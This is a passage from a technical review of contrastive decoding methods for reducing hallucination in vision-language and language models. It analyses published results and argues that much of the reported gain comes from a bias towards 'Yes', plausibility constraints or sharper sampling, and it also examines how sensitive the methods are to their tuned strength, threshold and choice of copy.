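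All three methods assume that the copy will hallucinate more than the intact model, so that subtracting its logits removes hallucinations. Leng and colleagues reported that VCD significantly reduced object hallucination in several families of models, without extra training or outside tools, and also did well on general benchmarks. Instruction contrastive decoding is based on the claim that a misleading prefix increases hallucination by making a model less certain how the text and image fit together. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes self-introspective decoding as an attempt to improve on both, on the grounds that corrupting a whole image or instruction adds too much noise for the copy to make useful mistakes.

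Leng and colleagues' original VCD results already gave some reason to doubt that the method reduces hallucination. On one set of adversarial POPE questions, VCD raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.1 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, from 75.5 to 80.0 for Qwen-VL and from 70.6 to 75.1 for InstructBLIP. Because half of the objects are present, the rate at which each model reported absent objects can be calculated from the published figures. This rate fell from about 43 to 36 per cent for InstructBLIP, but rose from 29 to 37 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20 to 24 per cent for Qwen-VL. Those two models hallucinated more, but their accuracy still rose because they recognised more of the objects that were present.

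### A push towards "Yes"

Yin and colleagues found the cause of this pattern. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and recorded how often the intact model, the noisy copy and VCD answered "Yes". The last two columns below follow from their accuracy and "Yes" rates. All numbers are percentages.

| Questions | Run | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects recognised | Absent objects reported |
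|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Intact model | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | Noisy copy | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | Intact model | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | Noisy copy | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

On the random COCO questions, the model answers "No" more often than "Yes". VCD brings its answers closer to an even split, and accuracy rises from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answers "Yes" too often. VCD makes it answer "Yes" even more often, and accuracy falls from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

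VCD needs a copy that hallucinates more than the intact model, but the noisy copy reported slightly fewer absent objects. It mostly erred by missing objects that were there, so it usually answered "No". Subtracting its logits therefore makes "Yes" more likely, whether or not the object is in the image.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of fruit. When they asked how many uncut fruits it contained, the model wrongly answered four. As they added noise, the answer dropped to three, then two, then none, because the model could make out less and less of the picture. The noise never exaggerated the original mistake, and VCD still answered four.

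Correcting a lean towards "No" makes a model more accurate, and someone who only wants right answers may not care how. But it also makes the model hallucinate more. On the random COCO questions, accuracy rose by 1.5 points while false reports of absent objects rose almost fourfold.

### Sham methods

If a push towards "Yes" is enough to raise the score, a cruder push should work too. Yin and colleagues tried two. One adds a request to the prompt to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the model gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities. Neither has any means of detecting a hallucination. These are the accuracies on the random COCO questions:

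| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 87.9 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| Close calls changed to "Yes" | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 |

At least one sham beat VCD on every model. The shams can also lower accuracy where the model already leans towards "Yes". On the adversarial GQA questions, changing close calls to "Yes" reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 76.4 per cent, worse than VCD, while the prompt left it almost unchanged at 80.5 per cent.

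Many developers tested their methods with sampling instead of greedy decoding, which gave the methods another way to raise scores. In one example, a model is asked about a mobile phone that isn't in the picture, and it gives "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent. Greedy decoding always picks "No", while sampling picks "Yes" about one time in eleven. A plausibility constraint with β at 0.1 sets the threshold at 9.12 per cent, which removes "Yes" and leaves only the correct answer to sample. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1 per cent with greedy decoding and 83.6 with sampling. A method that includes the constraint can recover some of that difference through the constraint alone, without the contrast.

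Yin and colleagues measured this by sampling with the constraint but no contrast on the GQA questions, where the models' answers are more evenly split. Across three models and three grades of question, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and VCD, which includes the constraint, raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, but in their own figures its share ranges from about half to nine-tenths. VCD beat the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Part of that difference may come from the same push toward "Yes" as before, since VCD also answered "Yes" more often in every comparison.

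The evidence against instruction contrastive decoding is clearer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method had the same accuracy, to one decimal place, as the constraint alone on all six sets of questions from COCO and A-OKVQA.

Adding VCD or self-introspective decoding to greedy decoding worsened results on every measure other than POPE that Yin and colleagues reported. VCD raised CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4 per cent and lowered the perception score on MME, a general test of vision-language models, from 1,475 to 1,390.

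### Does the contrast respond to hallucination?

These results concern only what the models output. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues asked whether the push that contrast gives to an answer depends on whether the model is hallucinating. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 COCO questions in POPE, with greedy decoding and α at 1. For each question they calculated

margin = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"

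shift = intact margin − perturbed margin

At this strength, contrast simply adds the shift to the intact margin. The researchers then took the model's "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A method that targets hallucinations should push them towards "No" harder than it pushes correct answers. The selectivity AUC is the probability that the shift pushes a randomly chosen hallucination harder towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means that the shift separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means that it pushes every hallucination harder than every correct answer.

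| Method | Selectivity AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49–0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.639 (0.60–0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 0.691 (0.66–0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD shifted nearly every hallucination in the wrong direction, and by about as much as it shifted correct answers. To check that their test was sensitive enough, Bendre and colleagues added an artificial shift that did target hallucinations, and they could detect it even when it was about one twenty-fourth the average size of VCD's shift.

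Their claim that the correction is "unrelated to hallucination at every layer" is too strong for the other two methods, instruction contrastive decoding and self-introspective decoding, whose intervals both lie well above 0.5. A relationship exists, but for instruction contrastive decoding it is too weak to be useful. The median "Yes" answer has a margin of 3.16, which gives "Yes" a probability of 95.9 per cent against "No". A shift of −0.17 lowers this to 95.2 per cent.

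Self-introspective decoding is harder to dismiss. It pushes hallucinations towards "Yes" by 1.61 and correct answers by 3.11, and the gap of 1.5 is almost half the median margin. A fixed penalty on "Yes" could cancel the shared push and leave a difference in the right direction. Hallucinations make up only 7 per cent of the "Yes" answers, and such a small group can't explain much of the variation in the shift. This weakens Bendre and colleagues' other argument, that hallucination explains less than 3 per cent of that variation. If the two groups were the same size, an AUC of 0.691 would correspond to about 11 per cent of the variation (assuming the shifts are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups).

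An AUC above 0.5 does not prove that the copy contributes anything. If the copy had the same margin on every question, it would add no information, and the shift would be the intact margin minus a constant. If the model is less confident when it hallucinates, as one would expect, the shift would still be smaller for hallucinations and the AUC would exceed 0.5. The proper benchmark for the AUC of 0.691 is therefore the AUC of the intact margin alone.

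#### Replacing the shift with a constant

In another control, Bendre and colleagues added the same number to the margin on every question, which changes how readily the model answers "Yes" but uses no information about the image. They first tried each method's average shift, then searched for the number that gave the highest accuracy.

| Method | Greedy, no contrast | With contrast | With its own average shift | With the best constant |
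|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49 | 85.04 | 86.48 | 86.86 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.47 | 85.04 | 84.93 | 86.89 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 85.47 | 85.89 | 86.43 | 86.89 |

The best constant beat all three methods. It multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.3, which again suggests that the model is too biased towards "No". Bendre and colleagues chose and scored this constant on the same 9,000 questions, but a single number fitted to that many questions can overfit only slightly.

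Comparing each method with its own average shift is the stricter test because it needs no search. When the shift no longer varied between questions, accuracy rose for VCD and self-introspective decoding but fell by 0.11 points, or about ten questions, for instruction contrastive decoding. On this benchmark, the errors introduced by varying the shift in self-introspective decoding outweighed any useful information it carried.

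Bendre and colleagues also tracked the shift across layers by applying the output stage to earlier layers. By layer 8, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the object was present, and by layer 12 it could tell whether the model was hallucinating. VCD's average shift on hallucinations stayed close to zero over those layers and peaked at layer 19. They accept that this delay is not decisive, because a late shift could still use earlier information. The analysis covers one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of yes-or-no questions, so the results could differ in larger models or in free description.

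### Greedy decoding and random noise

Bendre and colleagues tested free description with CHAIR, using 500 COCO images, three models and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The table gives CHAIR-S scores. α is 1 for the contrastive methods, and β is 0.1 wherever the constraint applies.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
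| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding gave the best score on all three models. VCD includes the constraint but did worse than the constraint alone on every model, so the contrast seems to have cancelled much of the constraint's benefit.

Self-introspective decoding beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points on LLaVA, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that the contrast contributes nothing to the improvement. However, that difference is smaller than the standard error of each percentage, which is about two points with 500 images. On the other two models, the method did worse than the constraint by 6.1 and 3.5 points. The paper's introduction extends the finding to instruction contrastive decoding, which the comparison leaves out.

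The last placebo replaces the difference between the two runs with random numbers that have the same average and spread, and keeps the constraint. In Bendre and colleagues' results for LLaVA, averaged over three runs of the experiment, CHAIR-S was 51.4 per cent with noise matched to VCD and 57.2 per cent with VCD itself. It was 51.5 per cent with noise matched to self-introspective decoding and 51.8 per cent with the real method. Their claim that noise does at least as well as the real methods holds for this model.

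The placebo's result differs by about two points from the 53.4 per cent scored with the constraint alone, which could easily be chance, so it does not show that noise improves descriptions. It is unclear from the paper whether each token receives its own random number or all the tokens at a given step share one. If they share one, the softmax function cancels it, and the placebo is identical to the constraint alone. Either way, the two should score about the same.

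#### Amplified and suppressed objects

Bendre and colleagues also report that contrast amplifies hallucinated objects more often than it suppresses them. Among the objects that the model named, this was true for all nine combinations of model and method. But this count is biased towards amplified words, because amplifying a word makes the model more likely to use it. When they looked at the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them, contrast suppressed hallucinated objects more often than it amplified them in six of the nine combinations, though in three of those six the difference was less than one percentage point.

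Counting amplified and suppressed objects is not the best test, because raising the logit of a hallucinated object does no harm if the logits of real objects rise by more. Among the top ten candidates, self-introspective decoding raised the logits of real objects by more than those of hallucinated ones on all three models, with an average gap of 0.34 to 0.70. For VCD and instruction contrastive decoding, the gap was less than 0.1 in either direction. These averages pool candidates from different steps, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that self-introspective decoding carries some information about which objects are real, but not enough for its descriptions to beat those from greedy decoding.

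### Multiple-choice questions

*CONCOR*, from November 2026, avoids a bias towards "Yes" by using multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues showed models 2,000 COCO images, each paired with one object that was present and four that were absent. They compared the two runs' logits for the five options before applying any constraint, and checked whether the contrast favoured the present object over the average of the absent ones.

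On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it did so for 41.6 per cent of questions with VCD, 74.7 per cent with self-introspective decoding and 93.6 per cent with instruction contrastive decoding. Accuracy was 71.1 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.2 per cent with VCD, 81.5 per cent with self-introspective decoding and 77.5 per cent with instruction contrastive decoding. The results for VCD agree with those of Bendre and colleagues. The two studies also agree on the direction of the effect of instruction contrastive decoding. On POPE, it pushed about three-quarters of hallucinations towards "No", but the push was too small to matter.

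The direction of the effect can also reverse between models. On InstructBLIP-13B, instruction contrastive decoding favoured the present object for only 5.6 per cent of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent. A misleading prefix that brings out errors in one model may have a quite different effect on another.

*CONCOR* does not include a placebo, and a copy that adds no information could still do well on it. If the copy gave all five options the same logit, contrast at α = 1 would only halve the temperature, as it does with a flat early prediction in DoLa. The contrast would favour the present object whenever the intact model already did, and sampled answers would become more accurate. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not compare the methods with greedy decoding, noise or a constant, so their accuracy gains may come partly from the lower temperature.

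They do raise a good objection to CHAIR, which is that colourful language can itself worsen the CHAIR-S score. In a separate experiment with 120 images, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B continue a description after either a neutral passage or one full of colours and adjectives, neither of which mentioned any new objects. The share of continuations with a hallucinated object was 20.0 per cent after the neutral passage and 31.7 per cent after the colourful one. All five contrastive methods they tested made descriptions more colourful in this sense, so a method could choose objects better and still get a worse CHAIR-S. CHAIR-I barely changed (23.7 against 24.1 per cent), because the colourful passage also led the model to mention more objects. Colourful language is therefore unlikely to explain why VCD had a CHAIR-I of 17.4 per cent in the tests by Bendre and colleagues, compared with 13.9 for greedy decoding.

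### Newer methods and their controls

Supporters of contrast can reply that these experiments mostly show that crude copies work poorly. Noise degrades the whole image, including parts irrelevant to the question. Developers have since tried many other ways to build the copy, and *CHASD* (2026) lists several, including cropped images, blank images and shuffled visual tokens. Two of the more promising ideas are to mask only the relevant part of the image and to alter the model's attention directly.

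Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for masking. In adversarial POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered "Yes", they looked for an object in the picture that might have misled the model, such as a motorcycle when the question was about a bicycle. Masking that object corrected 23.5 per cent of the errors in a selected set of 136, while masking an equally large area elsewhere, as a control, corrected 2.2 per cent. Some hallucinations therefore come from misreading the image rather than ignoring it, and a copy given only noise probably would not reproduce them.

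Their method masks the relevant region in the copy and steers both runs' attention towards that region. It reduced CHAIR-S on all eight models they tested. With a limit of 128 tokens, the score fell from 53.0 to 48.4 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31.2 to 26.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models also named more of the objects present.

The baseline, however, was plain sampling at a temperature of 1, while the new method used a strict plausibility constraint, with β at 0.4. The method also adds three times the copy's logits to those from the intact run whenever the two runs broadly agree. If they agree completely, this multiplies every difference between logits by four, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by four. Much of the gain could therefore come from moving closer to greedy decoding. On POPE's COCO questions, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 80.6 to 85.9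 per cent, but Bendre and colleagues got 85.5 per cent from the same model with greedy decoding and no contrast. Li and colleagues don't report results for greedy decoding or for the constraint alone.

*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses a separate vision network to find the most prominent parts of a picture, then masks 80 per cent of the picture's area in the copy. On adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised more of the objects present (84.7 per cent, up from 79.4), and a larger share of its "Yes" answers were correct (79.8 per cent, up from 75.5). A simple push towards "Yes" would normally raise the first figure and lower the second. Sharper sampling could raise both, however, and the study compares the method only with regular decoding and two other contrastive methods, without a constant, a "Yes" prompt or noise as a control. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal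 LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also samples its answers and uses regular decoding and VCD as baselines.

*Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes greedy decoding as a baseline, but its method first runs a separate object detector to check which objects in a draft are in the picture. Any improvement could come from the detector, so it would be weak evidence that a model's disagreement with its own copy is informative.

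The strongest reply comes from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, who alter attention in both runs. In one run, they adjust the attention heads that usually concentrate on text, so that the model relies more on the image. In the other, they weaken attention to the few visual tokens that matter most, and then subtract. With greedy decoding throughout, they report these results:

| Model and decoding | CHAIR-S | POPE accuracy |
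|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no contrast | 53.2 | 85.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD | 56.8 | 84.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASCD | 35.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no contrast | 31.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ASCD | 24.4 | 88.9 |

VCD again did worse than greedy decoding, which supports the critics. The objection about sampling does not apply to the ASCD rows. Wang and colleagues also ran their own controls, steering randomly chosen heads or suppressing the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens. Their targeted choices worked better, so it matters where in the network one intervenes.

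The ASCD experiments did not include a constant, a prompt asking for "Yes" or matched noise. This is a serious omission on POPE, because ASCD gained 1.2 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the best constant in the tests by Bendre and colleagues gained 1.4 on the same model. The omission matters less for the fall of 17.6 points in CHAIR-S, because no placebo tested so far has beaten greedy decoding on CHAIR. But a model can lower its CHAIR-S by naming fewer objects, and the published table gives neither the length of the descriptions nor the share of present objects that they mention.

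## Sensitivity to strength, threshold and choice of copy

Anyone who uses self-contrast has to choose a strength, a copy, usually a plausibility threshold, and sometimes a rule for when to contrast. The best choices differ between tasks, between models and even between two samples of the same benchmark. Researchers usually find them by trying several values on questions whose answers they know. Adaptive methods calculate the strength from the model's own probabilities, but most still contain a hand-tuned number.

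### Strength

Shi and colleagues set the contrast strength α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 where the document contradicted the model's training. When they varied α, 0.5 beat ordinary decoding on all three datasets, and higher values helped further only on the conflict tasks. These settings are a workable rule for someone who knows in advance whether the document conflicts with the model's training.

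Two invented questions show why one value may not suit both. In the first, a model must say how many World Cups Argentina has won, and it reads a document that correctly lists three. It still favors its outdated training, giving "Two" a probability of 0.60 and "Three" 0.25, compared with 0.80 and 0.10 without the document. In the second, the model must say who won the 1978 final. Its training and the document agree on Argentina, which gets a probability of 0.85 with or without the document. But the document also names the losing side, which raises the probability of "Netherlands" from 0.004 to 0.10.

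| α | "Two" (outdated) | "Three" (right) | "Argentina" (right) | "Netherlands" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The first question needs an α above about 0.73 and the second an α below about 0.66, so no fixed value gets both right. The document can't raise the probability of "Argentina" much because it was already high without the document, while the probability of a name that the document merely mentions rises by a factor of 25. A plausibility constraint of 0.1 doesn't exclude that name, since its probability of 0.10 is just above a tenth of the top probability, 0.85.

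The effect can be very large. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested context-aware decoding (CAD) at α = 1 on Llama-3-8B. On NQ-Swap, where the documents contain false answers, the share of answers matching the document rose from 47.8 to 77.9 per cent. But on TriviaQA, an ordinary set of trivia questions with supporting documents, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 40.2 per cent.

Duong and colleagues give the fullest record of tuned values, because they searched for the best settings of two rival methods before comparing them with SCOPE, their training method. Each cell below lists the best values found for Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

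| Task | Best α for CAD | Best weight for PMI decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia tables (ToTTo) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.06 |
| Restaurant data (E2E) | 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.09 |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 0.05, 0.30, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.40, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 |

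Across all their tasks, the best PMI weight ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, which corresponds to an α of about 0.05 to 0.25 in the general formula. The best α for CAD ranged from 0.01 to 0.40, always below the 0.5 that Shi and colleagues recommend. On ToTTo it was 0.01, which applies almost no contrast.

The best values also differ between models in ways that are hard to explain. On chat summaries, the best α for Llama-2-13B was six times as large as for Llama-2-7B, but on news summaries it was only a quarter as large. Some of this variation is probably noise, since small random differences can determine which setting scores highest when several score nearly the same. With its chosen α, Llama-2-13B's faithfulness score on chat summaries fell slightly on the test set, from 81.6 to 81.4.

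PMI decoding also has an entropy threshold above which it applies contrast. The best threshold was 3.25 in 17 of the 21 combinations of task and model, and it was never above 3.75. The best value looks stable, though a lower one might have done better if 3.25 was the lowest tested.

### Choice of copy

When the copy is a separate model, its size matters a good deal. Li and colleagues, who introduced contrastive decoding in 2022, tested pairs of GPT-2 models and got the best text by pairing the largest model with the smallest copy. A copy larger than the intact model made the text worse. Using a weaker copy helped only up to a point. With a crude table of three-word sequences as the copy, the text scored only 0.73 for resemblance to human writing, compared with more than 0.9 in their main results.

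They also varied the copy's temperature. A high temperature flattens the copy's predictions, so subtracting them no longer penalises repetition. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the copy's most probable tokens. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well, and they chose 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT.

The rule that a smaller copy is better comes from open-ended writing. For summaries, Li and colleagues found that subtracting a small summarization model gave a lower score than subtracting a flat distribution, which amounts to no contrast. On school mathematics, where subtracting a 7-billion-parameter copy had lowered accuracy, Chuang and colleagues later tried smaller copies. A 1.3-billion-parameter copy raised LLaMA-33B's score by about a point, to 34.9 per cent, but none of the copies improved the scores of the other three sizes of LLaMA.

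DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's. It divides the model's layers into two to four ranges, uses validation data to choose one range, and picks a layer within that range at each token. On TruthfulQA, the highest range worked best for every size of LLaMA. The lowest range worked best for every size on FACTOR, which asks for the right continuation of a long passage, and also on school mathematics. TruthfulQA and FACTOR both test factuality, but for the 80-layer LLaMA-65B the best range was layers 60 to 79 on TruthfulQA and layers 0 to 19 on FACTOR.

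Chuang and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of key facts, which form in the late layers, whereas FACTOR's long sentences contain many ordinary words that need no correction there. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing which range scored better. The choice of range also matters little on TruthfulQA. When the method could pick from all the layers, the share of true answers that outscored every false one (MC3) was 31.2 per cent for LLaMA-7B, compared with 32.1 for the chosen range and 19.2 for the plain model.

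A single fixed layer is much less stable. On one sample of mathematics problems the best layer for LLaMA-7B was the 10th, and on another from the same collection it was the 2nd. Tuning LLaMA-65B on each half of TruthfulQA gave layer 36 for one half and layer 72 for the other. Choosing layers at random was worse still for most models. It cut LLaMA-13B's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 61.1 to 53.8 per cent, although it raised LLaMA-7B's by 1.7 points.

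DoLa also needs a penalty on repeated text for long answers. This penalty improved DoLa's results on reasoning tasks but worsened the plain model's, so giving both the same penalty favours DoLa in a comparison. A strict plausibility threshold can also distort comparisons, because it moves sampling towards greedy decoding.

### Strength set by the divergence

AdaCAD replaces the fixed α in CAD with a new value at every token, equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document:

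α = JSD(prediction with document, prediction without document)

Wang and colleagues scale the divergence to run from 0 to 1. They take a large divergence to indicate a conflict, which calls for strong contrast, and a small one to indicate agreement.

In the original World Cup example, where the document raised "Three" from 0.05 to 0.40, the rule gives an α of about 0.14, which is more than the 0.09 or so needed to switch the answer from "Two" to "Three". The rule also keeps "Argentina" as the answer to the second question above, where α is only 0.06. But for the stubborn model it gives an α of 0.04, and the correction needs 0.73. The divergence measures how far the document moved the prediction, so it is small when a model ignores a document that contradicts it, the failure CAD was designed to correct.

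The results fit this picture. On NQ-Swap, AdaCAD followed the documents less often than CAD did, but it avoided CAD's losses elsewhere.

| Model and decoding | NQ-Swap | Average of five other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, greedy | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, CAD | 80.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, AdaCAD | 67.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, greedy | 47.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAD | 77.9 | 43.3 |
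| Llama-3-8B, AdaCAD | 62.3 | 62.6 |

Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD gained an average of 14.2 points over CAD and 2.4 over greedy decoding. The comparison with greedy decoding is the relevant one for deciding whether to use contrast at all, and with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B that gain comes mostly from NQ-Swap. On the other five sets, AdaCAD gained 0.7 points with Llama-2-13B and lost 0.3 with Llama-3-8B. It did better on summaries, raising an automatic faithfulness score by an average of 4.2 points over greedy decoding.

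For summaries, however, the researchers had to set a minimum α by hand. At the start of a long text, the two runs tend to agree on generic openings, so the divergence is close to zero and the method has almost no effect. The researchers chose a minimum of 0.3 based on the highest values they had seen on questions without a conflict, so they had to know which questions had no conflict.

The same experiments tested COIECD, a method that uses tuned thresholds to sort cases into conflict and no conflict. With the thresholds its developers recommend, it beat greedy decoding by 2.7 points on Llama-2-13B but trailed it by 1.8 points on Llama-3-8B.

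### Averaging the runs or choosing between them

Retrieval systems often supply a document that is irrelevant or wrong, and exaggerating its influence then makes matters worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, mix the two runs according to their entropy:

new logit = w × logit with document + (1 − w) × logit without document

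w = entropy without document / (entropy without document + entropy with document)

w rises above a half when the document makes the model more certain and falls below a half when it makes the model less certain. Since w always lies between 0 and 1, the rule averages the two runs, which is the opposite of the contrast in the method's name. This corresponds to an α between −1 and 0 in the general formula.

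The rule has no strength to tune, and it usually beat plain decoding with the retrieved passage. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Questions | Right passage, plain → adaptive | Wrong or irrelevant passage, plain → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.9 → 89.2 | 36.0 → 43.8 |
| Natural Questions | 63.1 → 62.0 | 14.4 → 18.7 |
| PopQA | 83.0 → 84.5 | 8.6 → 13.6 |

With the right passage, Kim and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 1.1 to 4.7 points across the four models tested. Over right and wrong passages together, it improved on plain decoding for every model and question set. The researchers also tried fixed values of w from 0 to 1. As w increased, accuracy rose and then fell, and no fixed value did as well as the adaptive one. Setting w = 1 is plain decoding with the document, so the best fixed value gave the document less weight than plain decoding does.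 CAD gives the document more weight than plain decoding does, and it scored lower than plain decoding on all three question sets.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, go further and choose one run at each token. They want to prevent a document from overwriting an answer that the model already had right. For example, a model that correctly dates the normalization of relations between the United States and China to January 1, 1979 may switch to 1978 after reading a passage that mentions an announcement in that year. Their rule has three branches:

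1. If the divergence between the runs is at most 0.3, and the run without the document prefers its top token to the next by at least 0.30 in probability, use the run without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the document prefers its top token by at least 0.05, use the run with the document.
3. Otherwise, use a form of contrast.

The last branch handled only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, and removing it in a small test hardly changed accuracy. So most of the benefit comes from choosing between two ordinary predictions rather than from exaggerating the difference between them.

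They tuned the divergence threshold on Llama-3.1-8B, with questions for which they knew whether the document should change the answer. With only the first branch's test in place, the sweep gave these accuracies:

| Divergence threshold | Document restates a known answer | Document contains a distractor | Document supplies a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
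| 0.3 | 96.8 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 45.5 |

A higher threshold protects more correct answers but blocks more corrections. Tao and Agrawal chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall accuracy, which depends on how many questions of each type the collection contains. In a collection of mostly helpful documents, 0.1 would have given the best accuracy. They had no separate set of questions for checking the choice, although they reused the same thresholds on two other models.

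The method's gain over plain decoding depends heavily on how answers are scored. The table gives averages over ten question sets, scored first by exact match with the reference answer and then by GPT-4o-mini, which accepts different wordings.

| Model | Exact match, plain → new method | GPT-4o-mini, plain → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9 → 59.4 | 73.4 → 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9 → 62.4 | 74.7 → 78.6 |
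| Ministral-3-8B | 45.8 → 56.2 | 75.3 → 76.5 |

A gain of 10 to 14 points shrinks to between 1 and 4 when the judge scores the answers. The comparison is not exact, because the judge scored a somewhat different set of questions for two of the models. But much of the larger gain probably comes from answers that match the expected wording better, since the judge marked nearly as many answers correct without the method as with it.

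Both rules discount the document when the model makes a confident prediction from memory, which helps if the document is false. In the earlier example, a false document raised the probability of "Four" World Cup wins from 0.01 to 0.20 in a model that correctly answered "Three" from memory. The averaging rule gives this document a weight of only 0.31 and keeps "Three" far ahead. The no-worse rule uses the run without the document, which also gives "Three". Both rules fail with the accurate document and the outdated model. The averaging rule gives the document a weight of 0.39 and widens the lead of "Two" from 5:4 to nearly 6:1, and the no-worse rule again uses the run without the document and answers "Two". "No worse" therefore means no worse than the model's memory, even when that memory is wrong.

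### Contrast only at uncertain tokens

*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the general formula only where the model is unsure. The tests use competition mathematics, so responses are judged by whether the final answer is correct, and there is no document to withhold. The method computes a confidence score at each token, equal to minus the average log-probability of the most probable candidates. When the model is confident, all but the top candidate have tiny probabilities, so the score is high.

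One method compares a token's score with those of recent tokens. If the score is among the lowest, the method contrasts the intact model's prediction with that of a copy whose input has meaningless placeholders in place of the most confident tokens in the reasoning so far. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged.

Accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points on four sets of competition problems for three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The sets are small. One year of the AIME, an American contest, has 30 problems, and the team ran each one eight times. The 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 73.3 to 77.1 per cent on the 2024 papers is therefore nine more correct answers out of 240.

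The method needs a strength and two cut-offs, one for contrasting a token and one for replacing it in the copy. Tang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs on the 2025 AIME and reused them on the other three contests. They write that all four pairs of cut-offs beat the baseline, but one pair left the 8-billion-parameter model at its baseline score of 67.9 per cent. Another pair raised it only to 68.3. The best pair raised it to 71.7, but that pair was not the best for the other two models. Their main results for the 2025 AIME use each model's best pair, so those gains are probably too high and the other three contests are a fairer test.

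The baseline samples at a temperature of 0.6. A copy full of placeholders makes flatter predictions, so subtracting them may act partly like lowering the temperature, as with DoLa's early layers. Testing whether the copy contributes anything more would require lowering the temperature at the same uncertain tokens without a copy. The paper does not report this control, so the gain over ordinary sampling could come just from sharpening the predictions at those tokens.

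### Tuning without labels

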